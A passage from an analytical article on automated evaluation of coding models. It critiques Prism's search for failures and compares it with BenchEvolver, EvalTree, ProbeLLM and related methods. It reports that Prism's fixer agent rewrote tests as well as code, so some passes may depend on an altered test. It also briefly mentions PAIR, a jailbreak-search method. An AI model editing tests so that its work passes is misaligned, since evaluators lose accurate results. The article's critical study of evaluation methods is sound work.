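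The fixer changed tests as well as code. It repeatedly had to correct both for Llama 3.1 405B, which sometimes used nonexistent functions in its solutions and tests. The preprint does not report how many passes depended on a changed test, or what share of failures came from faulty tests. The analysis also relied on GPT-4o to examine the tests, including those it wrote itself, and no human checked a sample.

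Language models also proved to be unreliable test writers in VIBEPASS, a Salesforce benchmark. It gave 12 leading models programming problems with subtly faulty solutions and asked for an input that would expose the fault. Of the inputs the models wrote, 86.4% were valid and 61.3% exposed the fault. The task was demanding, because most of the problems were of medium or hard difficulty and the typical faulty solution already passed 71% of its tests. But Prism's test writer must also state the correct output for each input. That is easy for "Even or Odd", but for a dynamic programming problem the model has to work out the answer without running any code, which can be harder than writing the program.

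### Why a search for failures finds faulty problems

Let q be the share of problems whose tests reject every correct solution, and let f be the true failure rate, meaning how often the target model's solution is actually wrong. A faulty problem always produces a failure. A sound problem, which the model gets with probability 1 − q, produces one with probability f. The observed failure rate is therefore

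q + (1 − q)f

If q is 10% and f is 5%, this comes to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%, almost three times the true rate. Faulty problems account for 0.10/0.145, or about 69%, of the failures. (In a few of these cases the solution would have been wrong anyway. The formula also leaves out repairs, which let a model satisfy a wrong test.)

The better the target model, the larger this share becomes:

| True failure rate | Failures due to faulty problems, q = 10% | Failures due to faulty problems, q = 2% |
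|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 4% |
| 20% | 36% | 9% |
| 5% | 69% | 29% |
| 1% | 92% | 67% |

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found the same pattern in a fixed benchmark. To study the failures of a model that is right 99% of the time, an evaluator needs the share of faulty problems to be well below 1%.

These figures assume that the evaluator picks problems without regard to the results. A search that rewards failure does worse if faulty problems are more common at some nodes than at others, as they were for GPT-4o. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% at every node, so there is no weakness to find. Suppose also that 5% of the problems are faulty at nine tenths of the nodes and 55% are faulty at the rest, perhaps because the expected outputs there are hard to work out. The average share of faulty problems is still 10%. The observed failure rate is just under 10% at the first group of nodes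 and 57% at the second, so the search concentrates on the second. If it draws half its problems from there, 30% of all its problems are faulty, and these account for 90% of the failures.

Prism writes a new problem each time it returns to a node, which represents a kind of problem. If the search selected a node because of one unlucky test, the five new problems in the third phase will usually show that the model isn't weak there. But the third phase can't correct for a node where many problems are faulty. If 55% are, the model will fail almost three of the five on average, which looks like a real weakness.

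### Writing the solution first

Prism has no reference solution to settle a disagreement between a test and the target model's code. *BenchEvolver* (June 2026) avoids this by writing the solution before the problem. It starts with a problem that models already solve and that has a known solution. A language model turns this solution into one for a new problem that needs a different algorithm, then writes the new problem's statement and test inputs. Running the new solution produces the expected outputs. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCODEBENCH*, also get their expected outputs by running code and write the statement last.

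In one example, the original problem gives a list of numbers and asks how many lists have the same differences between neighboring entries while keeping each entry within given limits. Every such list is the original with a constant added, so a program only needs to count the constants that keep every entry within its limits. The new version replaces subtraction with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit. The permitted values no longer form one continuous range, so the old approach fails.

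Working in this order ensures that the expected outputs agree with the reference solution, but the statement may still describe a different task. To catch this, the method compares the reference solution's answers to the public examples with answers from two other sources. One is a simple but slow brute-force program that tries every possibility, which a model writes from the statement alone. The other is a language model that works out the answers from the statement without seeing the solution. If the answers disagree, the method tries to repair the part at fault, and it rejects the problem if three repairs do not resolve the disagreement. It then runs the brute-force program on the hidden tests with small enough inputs.

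The instructions to the statement writer also forbid hints about the algorithm, which would rule out the last paragraph of "Even or Odd", and require a rule for breaking ties if a task has several valid answers. Without that rule, a test that accepts only one of those answers would reject correct solutions.

The developers compared writing the solution first with writing the statement first, using GPT-5.4-mini to write the problems in both cases. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 97.7% of the accepted problems from the full method valid, compared with 79.3% from the statement-first version. The method's memory of earlier attempts also mattered. When the developers removed it but still had the solution written first, the rate fell to 86.2%. With other models writing the problems, the full method's rate ranged from 89.9% to 96.7%.

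These rates are more relevant to Prism than a general estimate of how often models write bad problems, because *BenchEvolver* also generates problems adaptively. It tells the problem writer what errors the target models have made, and it accepts a new problem only if they do worse on it than on the original. Faulty problems easily meet this condition, so the selection probably raised the share of invalid problems. About a fifth of the accepted problems in the statement-first version were invalid, even after BenchEvolver's own checks. Prism also writes the statement first and selects for failure, and it has no reference solution.

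The developers released a public benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, with 91 problems, of which 64 are new and 27 are from among the hardest in LiveCodeBench. Human reviewers also checked the new problems for correctness and rated their quality. The eight models tested had pass@1 scores from 27.5% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) to 62.6% (GPT-5.5), whereas the best models score above 90% on recent versions of LiveCodeBench.

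The developers also removed new problems with a combined pass@1 below 5%, because they might be meaningless. Each of eight models made four attempts, so every remaining new problem was solved in at least two of 32 attempts. The rule removes many unsolvable problems, but also any sound problem that is too hard for all eight models. An evaluator looking for one model's weaknesses could use a less strict rule and keep only the failed problems that some other model has solved. The other model's solution shows that the tests accept at least one program, but this rule would miss any weakness that all the available models share.

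### Checking one solution against another

A reference solution can be wrong too. *ALGOBENCH* (Song, Cai and Zhao, July 2026) measured how often this happens when a method modifies existing contest problems. The authors started with 300 problems whose best algorithms they knew and applied ten kinds of change, such as raising the limit on input size or allowing the data to change between questions. Each change should make the original solution give wrong answers or use too much time or memory. Of 1,212 candidates, 598 passed all the checks.

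One check compared each new reference solution with a brute-force program on small inputs. When Song and colleagues left it out, 16.8% of the problems had an invalid reference solution, and with the check none did. The zero may partly reflect how they measured it, since a brute-force comparison cannot find errors in problems that have just passed one. The 16.8% is still a useful warning, because these problems came from human-written originals with known algorithms.

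*AutoCode* (2025), an earlier system in which language models write contest problems with reference solutions and tests, also relies on agreement between separately written solutions. Agreement is stronger evidence of correctness when the solutions' errors are independent. If each of two solutions has an independent 10% chance of being based on a misreading of the problem statement, both will be for only 1% of problems, and even then their answers may differ. Comparing answers can't detect these errors when both solutions are based on the same misreading.

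Another problem from Song and colleagues shows how models can share a mistake. It is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a program must choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. In the sampled runs, the models' solutions took the items with the most value per unit of weight first. This rule seems reasonable but can give the wrong answer. Suppose the limit is 10, and there is one item of weight 6 and value 7 and two items of weight 5 and value 5 each. The rule takes the heavier item, which leaves no room for another, and ends with a value of 7, while the two lighter items together are worth 10. Several solutions that use this rule would agree on the wrong answer. A brute-force program would find the right answer because it tries every combination, so it is a better check than another attempt at a clever solution.

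Brute force is too slow for large inputs, where a reference solution may fail because of memory or number size. It also does not suit every kind of task. For scientific programming problems, *BenchEvolver* instead has a model write up to three solutions from the statement alone and accepts the problem if the best one passes at least half of the tests. This can reveal a statement that leaves out something essential, but it is a weak test of correctness, because a problem could be accepted even if every solution failed half of the tests.

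### Tests that miss wrong solutions

The knapsack solutions in Song and colleagues' experiment passed every test, for a pass@1 of 100%. The researchers noticed the mistake only because they also checked which algorithm each program used. The reference solution was correct, but the tests included too few cases in which the tempting rule fails.

Such tests hide real weaknesses and increase the share of failures that are false. Suppose, as before, that 10% of problems are faulty and the true failure rate is 5%, but the tests now miss 40% of wrong solutions. The observed failure rate falls from 14.5% to 12.7%, and faulty problems account for 79% of failures instead of 69%.

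An early response was to add tests to existing benchmarks, as the EvalPlus project did in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Sharifloo and colleagues note that these versions increase test coverage to reveal mishandled edge cases. The benchmarks have reference solutions, so the expected output for a new input is easy to obtain. In Prism, adding tests would increase the chance that at least one expected output is wrong. If each test independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, a set of 10 would contain at least one wrong test 18% of the time, and a set of 50 would do so 64% of the time.

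*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026), a method for training models rather than evaluating them, avoids this problem by leaving out the expected outputs. A language model writes 16 solutions to a problem and 16 inputs meant to break them, and the program records only whether each solution crashes or fails to finish. This rules out wrong expected outputs, but it also means that the method can't catch a solution that runs normally and gives a wrong answer, such as "Odd" for 4. The method also discards any input that breaks all 16 solutions, because such inputs usually violate the problem's rules. That is sensible in training, but in a search for failures it would discard the cases where the target model fails every time.

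Another way to find useful inputs is to look for ones on which solutions disagree. *AdverMCTS*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a tree search in which one model writes solutions while another looks for such disagreements and turns them into new tests. Each test that breaks a solution stays in the set, so later solutions must pass more tests. If a problem has only one valid answer, a disagreement proves that at least one solution is wrong, but the evaluator still needs a reference solution or a brute-force program to tell which.

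### Whether a "hard" problem is hard

Prism labels each problem with the difficulty it requested from the problem writer, GPT-4o-mini. For example, when it requests a hard problem about recursion, it labels the result "hard" regardless of how difficult the problem actually is. The first-phase reward then gives extra credit for solving it.

Majdinasab and colleagues report how often each model solved the problems at each level, averaged over the whole tree and three runs:

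| Requested difficulty | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 83% | 83% | 85% | 42% | 19% |
| Easy | 73% | 63% | 72% | 22% | 22% |
| Medium | 44% | 35% | 43% | 16% | 3% |
| Hard | 33% | 21% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Very hard | 26% | 24% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels carry some information, since every model did much better on very easy problems than on very hard ones. Neighboring levels are less distinct. Llama 3.1 405B solved more hard problems than medium ones, GPT-4o-mini solved slightly more very hard problems than hard ones, and the smallest model did slightly better on easy problems than on very easy ones. Some levels have so few problems that these reversals may be due to chance.

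The overall decline also doesn't prove that the problems themselves became harder. The search chose which nodes to visit, so the mix of concepts differs between levels, and deeper nodes tend to combine more of them. Expected outputs are also harder to work out for harder problems, so the target model probably writes more wrong tests at the higher levels, which would lower its success rate even if its solutions were equally good. To check the labels properly, an evaluator would need the same concepts at every level, reference solutions, and problems chosen without regard to the results.

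Difficulty labels written by people can also mislead when the test-taker is a language model. *BenchEvolver* found that 57 of 80 LiveCodeBench problems labeled "hard" were already saturated for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some changes make a problem harder for a predictable reason. In one experiment, Song and colleagues raised the maximum input size in stages from 2,000 to 200,000. Performance fell most between 10,000 and 50,000, where many quadratic-time programs become too slow. Such a program needs about 100 million steps at 10,000 and 2.5 billion at 50,000. They also compared several features of the modified problems with pass@1. The distance between the old and new algorithms, measured on a scale they drew up by hand, predicted difficulty best, with a correlation of −0.67. Similarity of wording predicted it less well (0.38). These figures are rough because the analysis seems to cover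 only a pilot set of 11 problems. The paper's pass rates also vary with the set of problems. GPT-4o's is 50.0% in one comparison and 72.7% in another.

*BenchEvolver* gives each target model four attempts at a new problem and calculates difficulty from the share that succeed, rather than assigning a difficulty label. Models could also fail because a problem is faulty, so the method checks validity first. Six experts in competitive programming reviewed 207 of the new problems alongside 72 originals, without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, they rated the new problems harder on average than the originals (3.21 versus 1.83) and clearer (4.83 versus 4.45). The clarity ratings suggest that confusing statements were not the main reason the models failed.

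Measured difficulty still depends on the model. Qwen-3.7-Max had the lowest pass@1 of the eight models on the original hard problems, at 74.4%, but the second highest on the new problems derived from them, at 58.6%. GPT-5.4 fell from 94.8% on the originals to 49.7% on the new problems. Prism's five levels are the same for every target model, so they cannot represent a difference like this.

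## What the trees showed about the models tested

For the preprint, Majdinasab and colleagues ran Prism on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and on three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They ran it three times on each model and published the averages. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the problems, and GPT-4o analyzed the failures. All five models date from 2024, so the results are now mainly useful as a check on the method.

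### Tree size as a score

In the first phase, GPT-4o's tree grew to 150 nodes, GPT-4o-mini's to 142, Llama 3.1 405B's to 131 and Llama 3.1 8B's to 50. The figures of 150 and 50 look rounded. A node can branch in this phase only after the target model does well there, so Majdinasab and colleagues read a larger tree as a sign of greater ability. The largest and smallest trees fit this interpretation. Llama 3.1 8B's tree had few nodes beyond depth 3 or above easy difficulty, whereas most of GPT-4o's nodes were hard or very hard.

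Tree size is a less reliable guide to success rate for the three strongest models. GPT-4o-mini had a larger tree than Llama 3.1 405B, but Llama solved a larger share of the problems at all five difficulty levels. GPT-4o had the largest tree of all, but at every level Llama's success rate was either higher or within one percentage point of GPT-4o's. One possible reason is that the first-phase reward also depends on the number of attempts, so two models with the same success rate can grow different trees. Random choices and when the values happened to settle could also account for a difference of ten or twenty nodes.

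In the second phase the nodes branch where the model fails, so a large number of nodes is a sign of weakness. Majdinasab and colleagues therefore compared each concept's share of the tree in the two phases. A concept with a small share in the first phase and a large one in the second should be a weak spot. For GPT-4o, data structures rose from 9.6% to 11.7% and error handling from 9.0% to 10.6%. For Llama 3.1 405B, error handling fell from 10.5% to 8.2%, which suggests a strength and agrees with its success rate there, the highest of its ten. (The preprint describes these figures as the percentage of nodes containing a concept. But they add up to 100%, which they would not do if many nodes had several concepts, so they are probably shares of all concept labels.)

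This comparison is unreliable. GPT-4o solved only 32% of the problems involving dynamic programming, its worst result for any concept, but the comparison would make dynamic programming a mild strength because its share of GPT-4o's tree fell from 10.3% to 9.7%. If the search ignored concepts, each would have a share of about 10%, and all of GPT-4o's shares in both phases were between 8.2% and 11.9%.

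The preprint also counts the nodes in the whole tree and treats a higher count as a sign of less success, although first-phase nodes are a sign of more success. The third phase adds nodes wherever the model kept failing, and it produced most of the nodes in the trees of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

### Success by concept

The success rates are easier to interpret than the node counts. Majdinasab and colleagues averaged them over the whole tree and all three runs:

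| Concept | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 53% | 48% | 55% | 21% | 10% |
| Conditionals | 46% | 45% | 48% | 32% | 18% |
| Functions | 60% | 42% | 56% | 24% | 23% |
| Data structures | 45% | 44% | 51% | 24% | 11% |
| Algorithms | 49% | 48% | 59% | 33% | 17% |
| Error handling | 47% | 49% | 61% | 27% | 13% |
| Recursion | 52% | 43% | 57% | 29% | 20% |
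| Sorting | 52% | 39% | 55% | 31% | 13% |
| Searching | 58% | 47% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Dynamic programming | 32% | 34% | 49% | 23% | 8% |
| Average of the ten | 49% | 44% | 55% | 27% | 15% |

Size made a large difference within the Llama family, where the average rose from 15% to 27% to 55%. The preprint also discusses the effect of architecture, but the experiment cannot isolate it because the OpenAI and Meta models differ in many other ways, including training.

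Dynamic programming was the worst or second-worst concept for every model. If the concepts had ranked at random and independently for each model, the chance of any concept ranking that low for all of them would be about 0.3%. But the rankings were not independent, because the same writer supplied every model's problems, so part of the agreement may come from the problems rather than from a shared lack of skill.

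Difficulty could also explain part of the result, because many of the dynamic programming nodes were deep in the tree, but GPT-4o probably did worse on these problems than expected from the difficulty labels. It solved 33% of hard problems and 26% of very hard ones, so difficulty alone could account for its 32% success on dynamic programming only if nearly all of those problems were at these two levels. That is unlikely, because the search starts with all ten concepts at the lowest level. The weakness could still be in GPT-4o's tests as much as in its solutions.

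Other claims about concepts have less support. Majdinasab and colleagues say that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 405B consistently fail more on recursion, data structures and dynamic programming than on other concepts. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both did slightly better on recursion than on their average concept.

### One failure under several concepts

A second set of results breaks down the failure rates by concept and difficulty, grouping very easy problems with easy ones and hard problems with very hard ones. The rates vary by model and difficulty but hardly at all by concept, so the breakdown reveals less about each model's weaknesses than it should. On hard and very hard problems, GPT-4o's failure rate is 66% or 67% for all ten concepts, and GPT-4o-mini's is between 88% and 90%.

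This may be because each problem counts under every concept it contains. A concept's success rate is the number of successes at nodes that include it, divided by the number of those nodes. If a problem combines sorting, searching and recursion, one failure lowers the success rates of all three.

Suppose a model fails a share a of the problems that involve dynamic programming and a smaller share b of those that do not. Let s be the share of all problems that involve dynamic programming, and assume that it is equally common alongside every other concept. The failure rate for dynamic programming is then a, and the failure rate for any other concept is

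s·a + (1 − s)·b

The two published failure rates differ by (1 − s)(a − b), where s is the share of problems that include dynamic programming, and a and b are the model's failure rates on problems with and without it. The published difference therefore falls further below the real difference, a − b, as more problems include dynamic programming. Suppose the model fails 70% of problems with it and 40% of those without. If nine in ten problems include it, the published rates will be 70% for dynamic programming and 67% for everything else. If only three in ten include it, the rates will be 70% and 49%.

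Near-identical rates could therefore mean that GPT-4o was equally weak on all ten concepts at the hard levels, or that most of the problems combined too many concepts for a real difference to show.

The easier levels provide some evidence of overlap:

| Model and level | Concepts with failures | Failure rate for each | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, very easy and easy | data structures, dynamic programming, functions, sorting | 60% | no failures |
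| Llama 3.1 405B, very easy and easy | algorithms, dynamic programming, recursion, searching | 50% | no failures |
| GPT-4o, medium | conditionals, data structures, error handling, functions, searching | 75% | no failures |
| Llama 3.1 405B, medium | all except algorithms | 85% | no failures |

Five separate weaknesses would be unlikely to each produce a failure rate of exactly 75% while the other five concepts had no failures. A single node combining the five concepts would produce this pattern if GPT-4o failed three quarters of the attempts there, and several nodes with similar sets of concepts could too. A reader might count five weaknesses at the medium level when the search had found only one difficult combination.

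These figures also conflict with the success rates above. GPT-4o has no failures on very easy or easy problems under any concept, but the overall rates by difficulty show it failed 17% of the very easy problems and 27% of the easy ones. Counting a problem several times cannot explain this, because every problem has at least one concept, so each failure would have to appear under at least one. The two sets of results must cover different attempts or define failure differently. For example, the breakdown might include only the nodes that the search was still testing at the end. A concept marked as mastered at the easy levels might then have had no easy problems left in the sample.

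The conflict also affects the main finding about dynamic programming. In the breakdown, GPT-4o has no failures up to the medium level and a 67% failure rate above it, for both loops and dynamic programming. Over the whole tree, however, its success rates are 53% for loops and 32% for dynamic programming. If both sets of figures described the same attempts, about 70% of the loop problems and practically all the dynamic programming problems would have to be hard or very hard. The preprint's text also describes dynamic programming as a particular difficulty for GPT-4o at the medium and hard levels, although the breakdown shows no failures at the medium level.

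### Finding the concept responsible

Majdinasab and colleagues treat a failure on a combined problem as a sign of weakness in at least one of its concepts, which Prism can then identify by further testing. But a model might handle each concept well and fail only when it has to combine them. Suppose it solves 90% of sorting problems and 80% of dynamic programming problems at the same difficulty. If combined problems require both skills, and the two kinds of failure are independent, the model should solve about 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of them. A much lower result, such as 40%, would suggest that combining the concepts causes additional failures.

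This comparison requires equally difficult problems on each concept alone and on the combination. Prism may not produce them, because its search can reach hard problems that combine sorting with dynamic programming without testing hard problems on either concept alone.

The preprint includes success rates for pairs of concepts. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on dynamic programming was already low and fell further when a problem added another concept. Some of the rates for Llama 3.1 8B are based on little data. The model solved 22% of problems that combined searching and sorting, with an average of almost 13 visits per run. It solved all the problems that combined algorithms and recursion, with between five and six visits per run, even though its overall success rate was 17% for algorithms and 20% for recursion. The success rate for functions combined with sorting is listed as 0%, but that pair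 had zero visits, so it was untested and the rate is not evidence of failure.

An evaluator could instead fit a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each concept while holding the others and the difficulty level constant. With ten concepts and five levels, a simple version estimates 15 numbers: a baseline, ten concept effects and four differences between levels. Adding an effect for each of the 45 possible pairs of concepts brings the total to 60, more than the number of nodes in Llama 3.1 8B's first-phase tree. If two concepts always appear together, no statistical method can separate their effects.

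### What went wrong in the code

The types of error suggest that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B failed in different ways. GPT-4o had the most errors in implementing algorithms, with a peak of 35.8 per run on dynamic programming problems. It also had many index errors, in which a program tries to access a list position that does not exist. These reached 29.6 per run for conditionals and 26.7 for data structures. Llama's errors were most common on problems involving functions, with 19.5 case-sensitivity errors and 15.3 index errors per run. On recursion it had fewer than four errors of any type.

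These counts depend on how many problems the search generated for each concept, and one mistake can cause errors in several tests and again in each repair. The counts also have the same problem with combined concepts. The index errors under "conditionals" probably came from lists in problems that also used conditionals, since a conditional only chooses which code to run and cannot by itself access a missing list position.

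Majdinasab and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B often had the right logic but wrote incorrect code. It invented dictionary keys, put pieces of code in the wrong place or ignored the required output format, which made the program reject its answer immediately. A developer would want to know about these failures, but better instructions or a less strict program might fix the formatting ones. They are weak evidence of whether Llama can sort a list or write a recursive function, yet they lower its score on whatever concepts the problem contained.

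The diagnosis of GPT-4o is less consistent. The main text attributes many of its failures to problems that require deep reasoning, while the appendix concludes that both models understand algorithms well and mostly fail on implementation details. The category "algorithm implementation" could cover both a wrong method and a coding slip in the right one, so it does not settle which account is right. Sharifloo and colleagues sorted such errors by inspecting the failed programs, whereas Prism had GPT-4o sort them.

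The preprint's figures for the fixer seem to count only successful interventions. Llama 3.1 70B failed every very hard problem it reached, which should have triggered the fixer each time, but the preprint lists no interventions for that model at that level.

On this reading, if each of the 15 or so nodes for very easy problems had one evaluation, about 12.5 evaluations succeeded, and 4.67 of those needed the fixer. GPT-4o would then have solved only about half of the very easy problems without the fixer, which would have succeeded on about 65% of the problems that reached it.

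Many interventions and a high success rate could reflect strong program repair, as Majdinasab and colleagues interpret them, or a fixer that often rewrote faulty tests.

### PrismBench and newer models

The preprint presented Prism as a comprehensive assessment of what a model can do. In the 2026 article on eight models, Majdinasab and colleagues put more emphasis on exposing and analyzing failure modes, which suits a search designed to find failures. They also proposed metrics for comparing models systematically and announced a public leaderboard.

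The published search trees may be more useful than the leaderboard for checking these results. In the preprint, the full tree contains each problem and its solutions, tests, attempts and analysis. Another researcher could use such records to count each failure once, compare problems that differ by a single concept, and check which attempts the conflicting success rates cover.

The PrismBench software has also become more flexible. Users can add their own agents, test environments and search phases, according to its documentation. Majdinasab and colleagues note in the README that it works with any model that can be reached through an OpenAI-compatible interface. An evaluator could therefore run the search on a current model without rebuilding the system.

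There appears to be no published Prism run on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how often its ten concepts and five levels would still expose failures. The very easy and easy problems would probably expose few, because newer models score close to perfect on HumanEval. Hard combinations might still cause failures, as *BenchEvolver*'s new problems did for models released in 2026. Faulty tests would also matter more for such strong models, unless the models have become much better at writing tests.

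Current models still fail often on longer programming work. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* measures how code quality declines as AI systems work on a codebase, using 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. On the strict measure, GPT-6 Astra, working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 16.3% of the checkpoints, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14.3%. Both solved about 70% on the less demanding "core" measure.

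Labels such as "loops" and "sorting" would not describe failures of this kind very well. Evaluators can replace Prism's concepts, so they could choose labels for the tasks involved in maintaining a program, such as adding a feature without breaking an old one. They would also need an environment that preserves the code between steps, because the original experiment tested each problem separately.

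## How failed problems are turned into named weaknesses

A weakness is a type of problem that a model fails more often than others, so finding one requires comparing the problems it failed with those it solved. Suppose a model fails 30 of 100 Python problems, and 24 of those 30 involve lists. If 56 of the 70 solved problems also involve lists, the model fails 30% of problems with lists (24 of 80) and 30% of those without (6 of 20), so these results show no particular weakness with lists. A weakness should also hold on new problems, because any 30 failures will have something in common by chance, and a language model told to find a pattern will usually produce one.

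Even a single failure is easy to misname. *AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic search for weaknesses in which Claude 3 Sonnet had to write a function that turns a Python set into a list in its original order. This is impossible because a Python set does not keep an order, but Claude's answer mistakenly included a sample output in the original order. The paper instead describes the error as putting duplicates into the set. Python allows this and drops the duplicates, so a developer who relied on that description would correct the wrong behavior.

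A weakness can be named after what the problem requires or after what went wrong. A weakness profile lists, in words, the capabilities on which a model performs poorly, such as "writing recursive functions." A failure mode is a kind of error, such as leaving out the case that ends the recursion. Sharifloo and colleagues found failure modes by reading failed programs. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) automates this kind of work by having a language model describe the issue behind each failure and build categories from the descriptions. The project covered 83 models and 35 datasets.

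### Sorting a benchmark after the test

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's results on an existing benchmark. The method sorts the benchmark's problems into a tree, with broad capabilities at the top and single problems at the bottom, and then looks for branches where the model did badly. It derives the capabilities from the problems, whereas Prism grows its tree during the test from concepts that people chose in advance.

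To build the tree, GPT-4o mini reads each problem with its correct solution and writes a phrase describing the skill required, leaving out the details of the problem. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. K-means, a standard clustering method, then uses these numbers to divide the problems into groups. The program tries every number of groups from two to ten and keeps the division with the highest silhouette score, which is high when items are close to their own group and far from the others. It divides each group again in the same way until it reaches single problems or finds no good division. Finally, GPT-4o mini works up from the bottom, summarizing the descriptions below each node in one phrase.

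These steps don't use the target model's answers, so every model tested on the benchmark can use the same tree. The program then computes the target model's accuracy at each node. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems that involved calculating combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that involved analyzing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

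To decide which nodes are weak, the user sets an accuracy threshold, such as 50%. At each node, a binomial test gives the probability of so few correct answers, or fewer, if the model's true accuracy were equal to the threshold. The node counts as weak if this probability is below 5%. At a threshold of 50%, a node with 100 problems is weak if the model solves 41 or fewer, and a node with 20 problems is weak if it solves five or fewer. (Zeng and colleagues do not correct for running this test at many nodes.)

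The program works down from the top of the tree. It reports a weak node if all its children with at least 20 problems are also weak, and then ignores everything below that node. The condition on children prevents names that are too broad. For example, if a model is weak at algebra overall but good at basic operations, the program moves down and may report only abstract algebra.

The same condition can also make the program miss a real weakness. Suppose a node has five children with 20 problems each, and the model solves seven problems at every child. With 35 correct answers out of 100, the parent is clearly below 50%. But seven out of 20 is not low enough to pass the test, so the program reports neither the parent nor any of the children. It will find this weakness only if a node further down passes.

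A capability also describes the whole problem, though the model may have gotten only part of it wrong. The `running_sum` program described earlier computes every sum correctly and fails only because it returns an ordinary list. EvalTree would count this failure under whatever phrase GPT-4o mini wrote for the problem, which might be about calculating running totals. To avoid this, *CRAFT* (2026) pairs each prompt with one grading criterion at a time and groups the pairs, so a prompt can appear under several capabilities. In coding, individual unit tests could serve as the criteria.

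Sometimes a weak node reveals a problem with the grading. Zeng and colleagues also applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models at a node about inclusive and ethical communication. An unusually large share of the requests at that node were toxic, and when only one answer was toxic, voters chose it 87% of the time. GPT-4 had apparently lost votes by refusing those requests.

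### Planting weaknesses to find

Nobody knows the full list of a real model's weaknesses, so Zeng and colleagues invented a model whose weaknesses they did know. They wrote ten for MATH, including solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's solutions to its coefficients. The invented model solves a problem with probability

0.7 × dᵐ

where m is the number of planted weaknesses the problem involves and d sets how severe they are. With d = 0.2, the model solves 70% of ordinary problems, 14% of those that involve one weakness and about 3% of those that involve two.

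They compared EvalTree with two other methods. In TextDiff, a language model reads 50 failed and 50 solved problems and suggests weaknesses. QualEval assigns problems to 20 capabilities on a single level, without a tree. Each method named ten weaknesses from the simulated results for d = 0.2:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
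| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Precision is roughly the share of problems under the named weaknesses that involve a planted weakness. Recall is the share of problems with a planted weakness that fall under the named ones, and F1 combines the two. TextDiff and QualEval had high recall because the weaknesses they named were very broad. For example, TextDiff named the properties of polynomials and their roots, while EvalTree named Vieta's formulas.

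Real weaknesses are usually harder to find than these planted ones. Even in the mildest version of the test, with d = 0.5, one planted weakness cuts accuracy from 70% to 35%, a larger drop than the one between GPT-4o mini's two results on MATH. The invented model also fails only because of capabilities you can describe in a phrase, while a real model may fail because a problem is long or oddly worded.

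### Writing new problems to find failures

EvalTree cannot name a weakness that the benchmark barely tests. AutoDetect and ProbeLLM, like Prism, write new problems during the evaluation.

In AutoDetect, language models play three roles. An examiner divides a task such as Python coding into categories and specific points to test. A questioner writes five questions on each point, then adds more based on those where the target model scored lowest. An assessor reads the failures and suggests new points, which the examiner adds to the list. GPT-4 provides the reference answers and scores the target model's answers out of ten, with three or less counting as a failure. On coding, the failure rate ranged from 15.7% for Llama 3 70B to 74.8% for Llama 2 7B.

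Three annotators checked 150 samples from coding, mathematics and instruction-following, and judged 87.3% of the reference answers correct. If the error rate on coding was similar, wrong reference answers could account for many of Llama 3 70B's failures but only a small share of Llama 2 7B's.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, accepted at ICML) uses Monte Carlo tree search, as Prism does, but each node in its tree is a single question rather than a kind of problem. The search starts from benchmark questions that the target model has failed, and a language model, the generator, writes new ones in one of two modes. To find new areas of weakness, the broad mode groups the questions so far by meaning, picks a typical one from each group and prompts the generator to choose a different topic. To test whether a failure recurs, the local mode has the generator change details of an existing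 question, such as a name or a property, but keep the topic. The generator can run Python code and search the web to check its reference answers.

Each mode has its own tree. To choose which question to build on, the program calculates a score for each node:

E/N + bonus

N is the number of new questions that the search has generated through this node, and E is the number of those that the target model failed. If a question about slicing lists has led to eight new questions and the model failed six, E/N is 0.75. This ratio is a true failure rate because E and N are both counts, whereas Prism's printed formula mistakenly divides an average by the number of visits. The bonus is the usual one for rarely tried nodes. The search uses the same rule to choose between the broad and local modes.

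### Grouping failures by kind of error

ProbeLLM groups failures by both the question and a description of the error, because grouping by question text alone would mostly sort them by topic. GPT-5.2 writes the description after comparing each wrong answer with the reference. An embedding model then converts the question and description together into numbers, and the clustering method HDBSCAN finds dense groups. Failures that fit no group count as noise.

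To name a cluster, a language model receives a few typical failures from its center and some from its edge. Each edge failure comes with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. Suppose the target model fails several questions about adding up part of a list, and all of them use negative positions, which count from the end. If the nearest solved questions are the same except that they use positive positions, the name should mention negative positions rather than lists or addition. Without the solved questions, the naming model could not identify which shared feature matters.

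### What a 90% failure rate shows

One set of ProbeLLM searches started from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. When GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and Llama 3.1 8B was the target, Llama failed 90% of ProbeLLM's questions, 46% of AutoDetect's and 38% of PAIR's. PAIR is a method for finding prompts that get around a model's safety training, and Huang and colleagues adapted it to ordinary questions.

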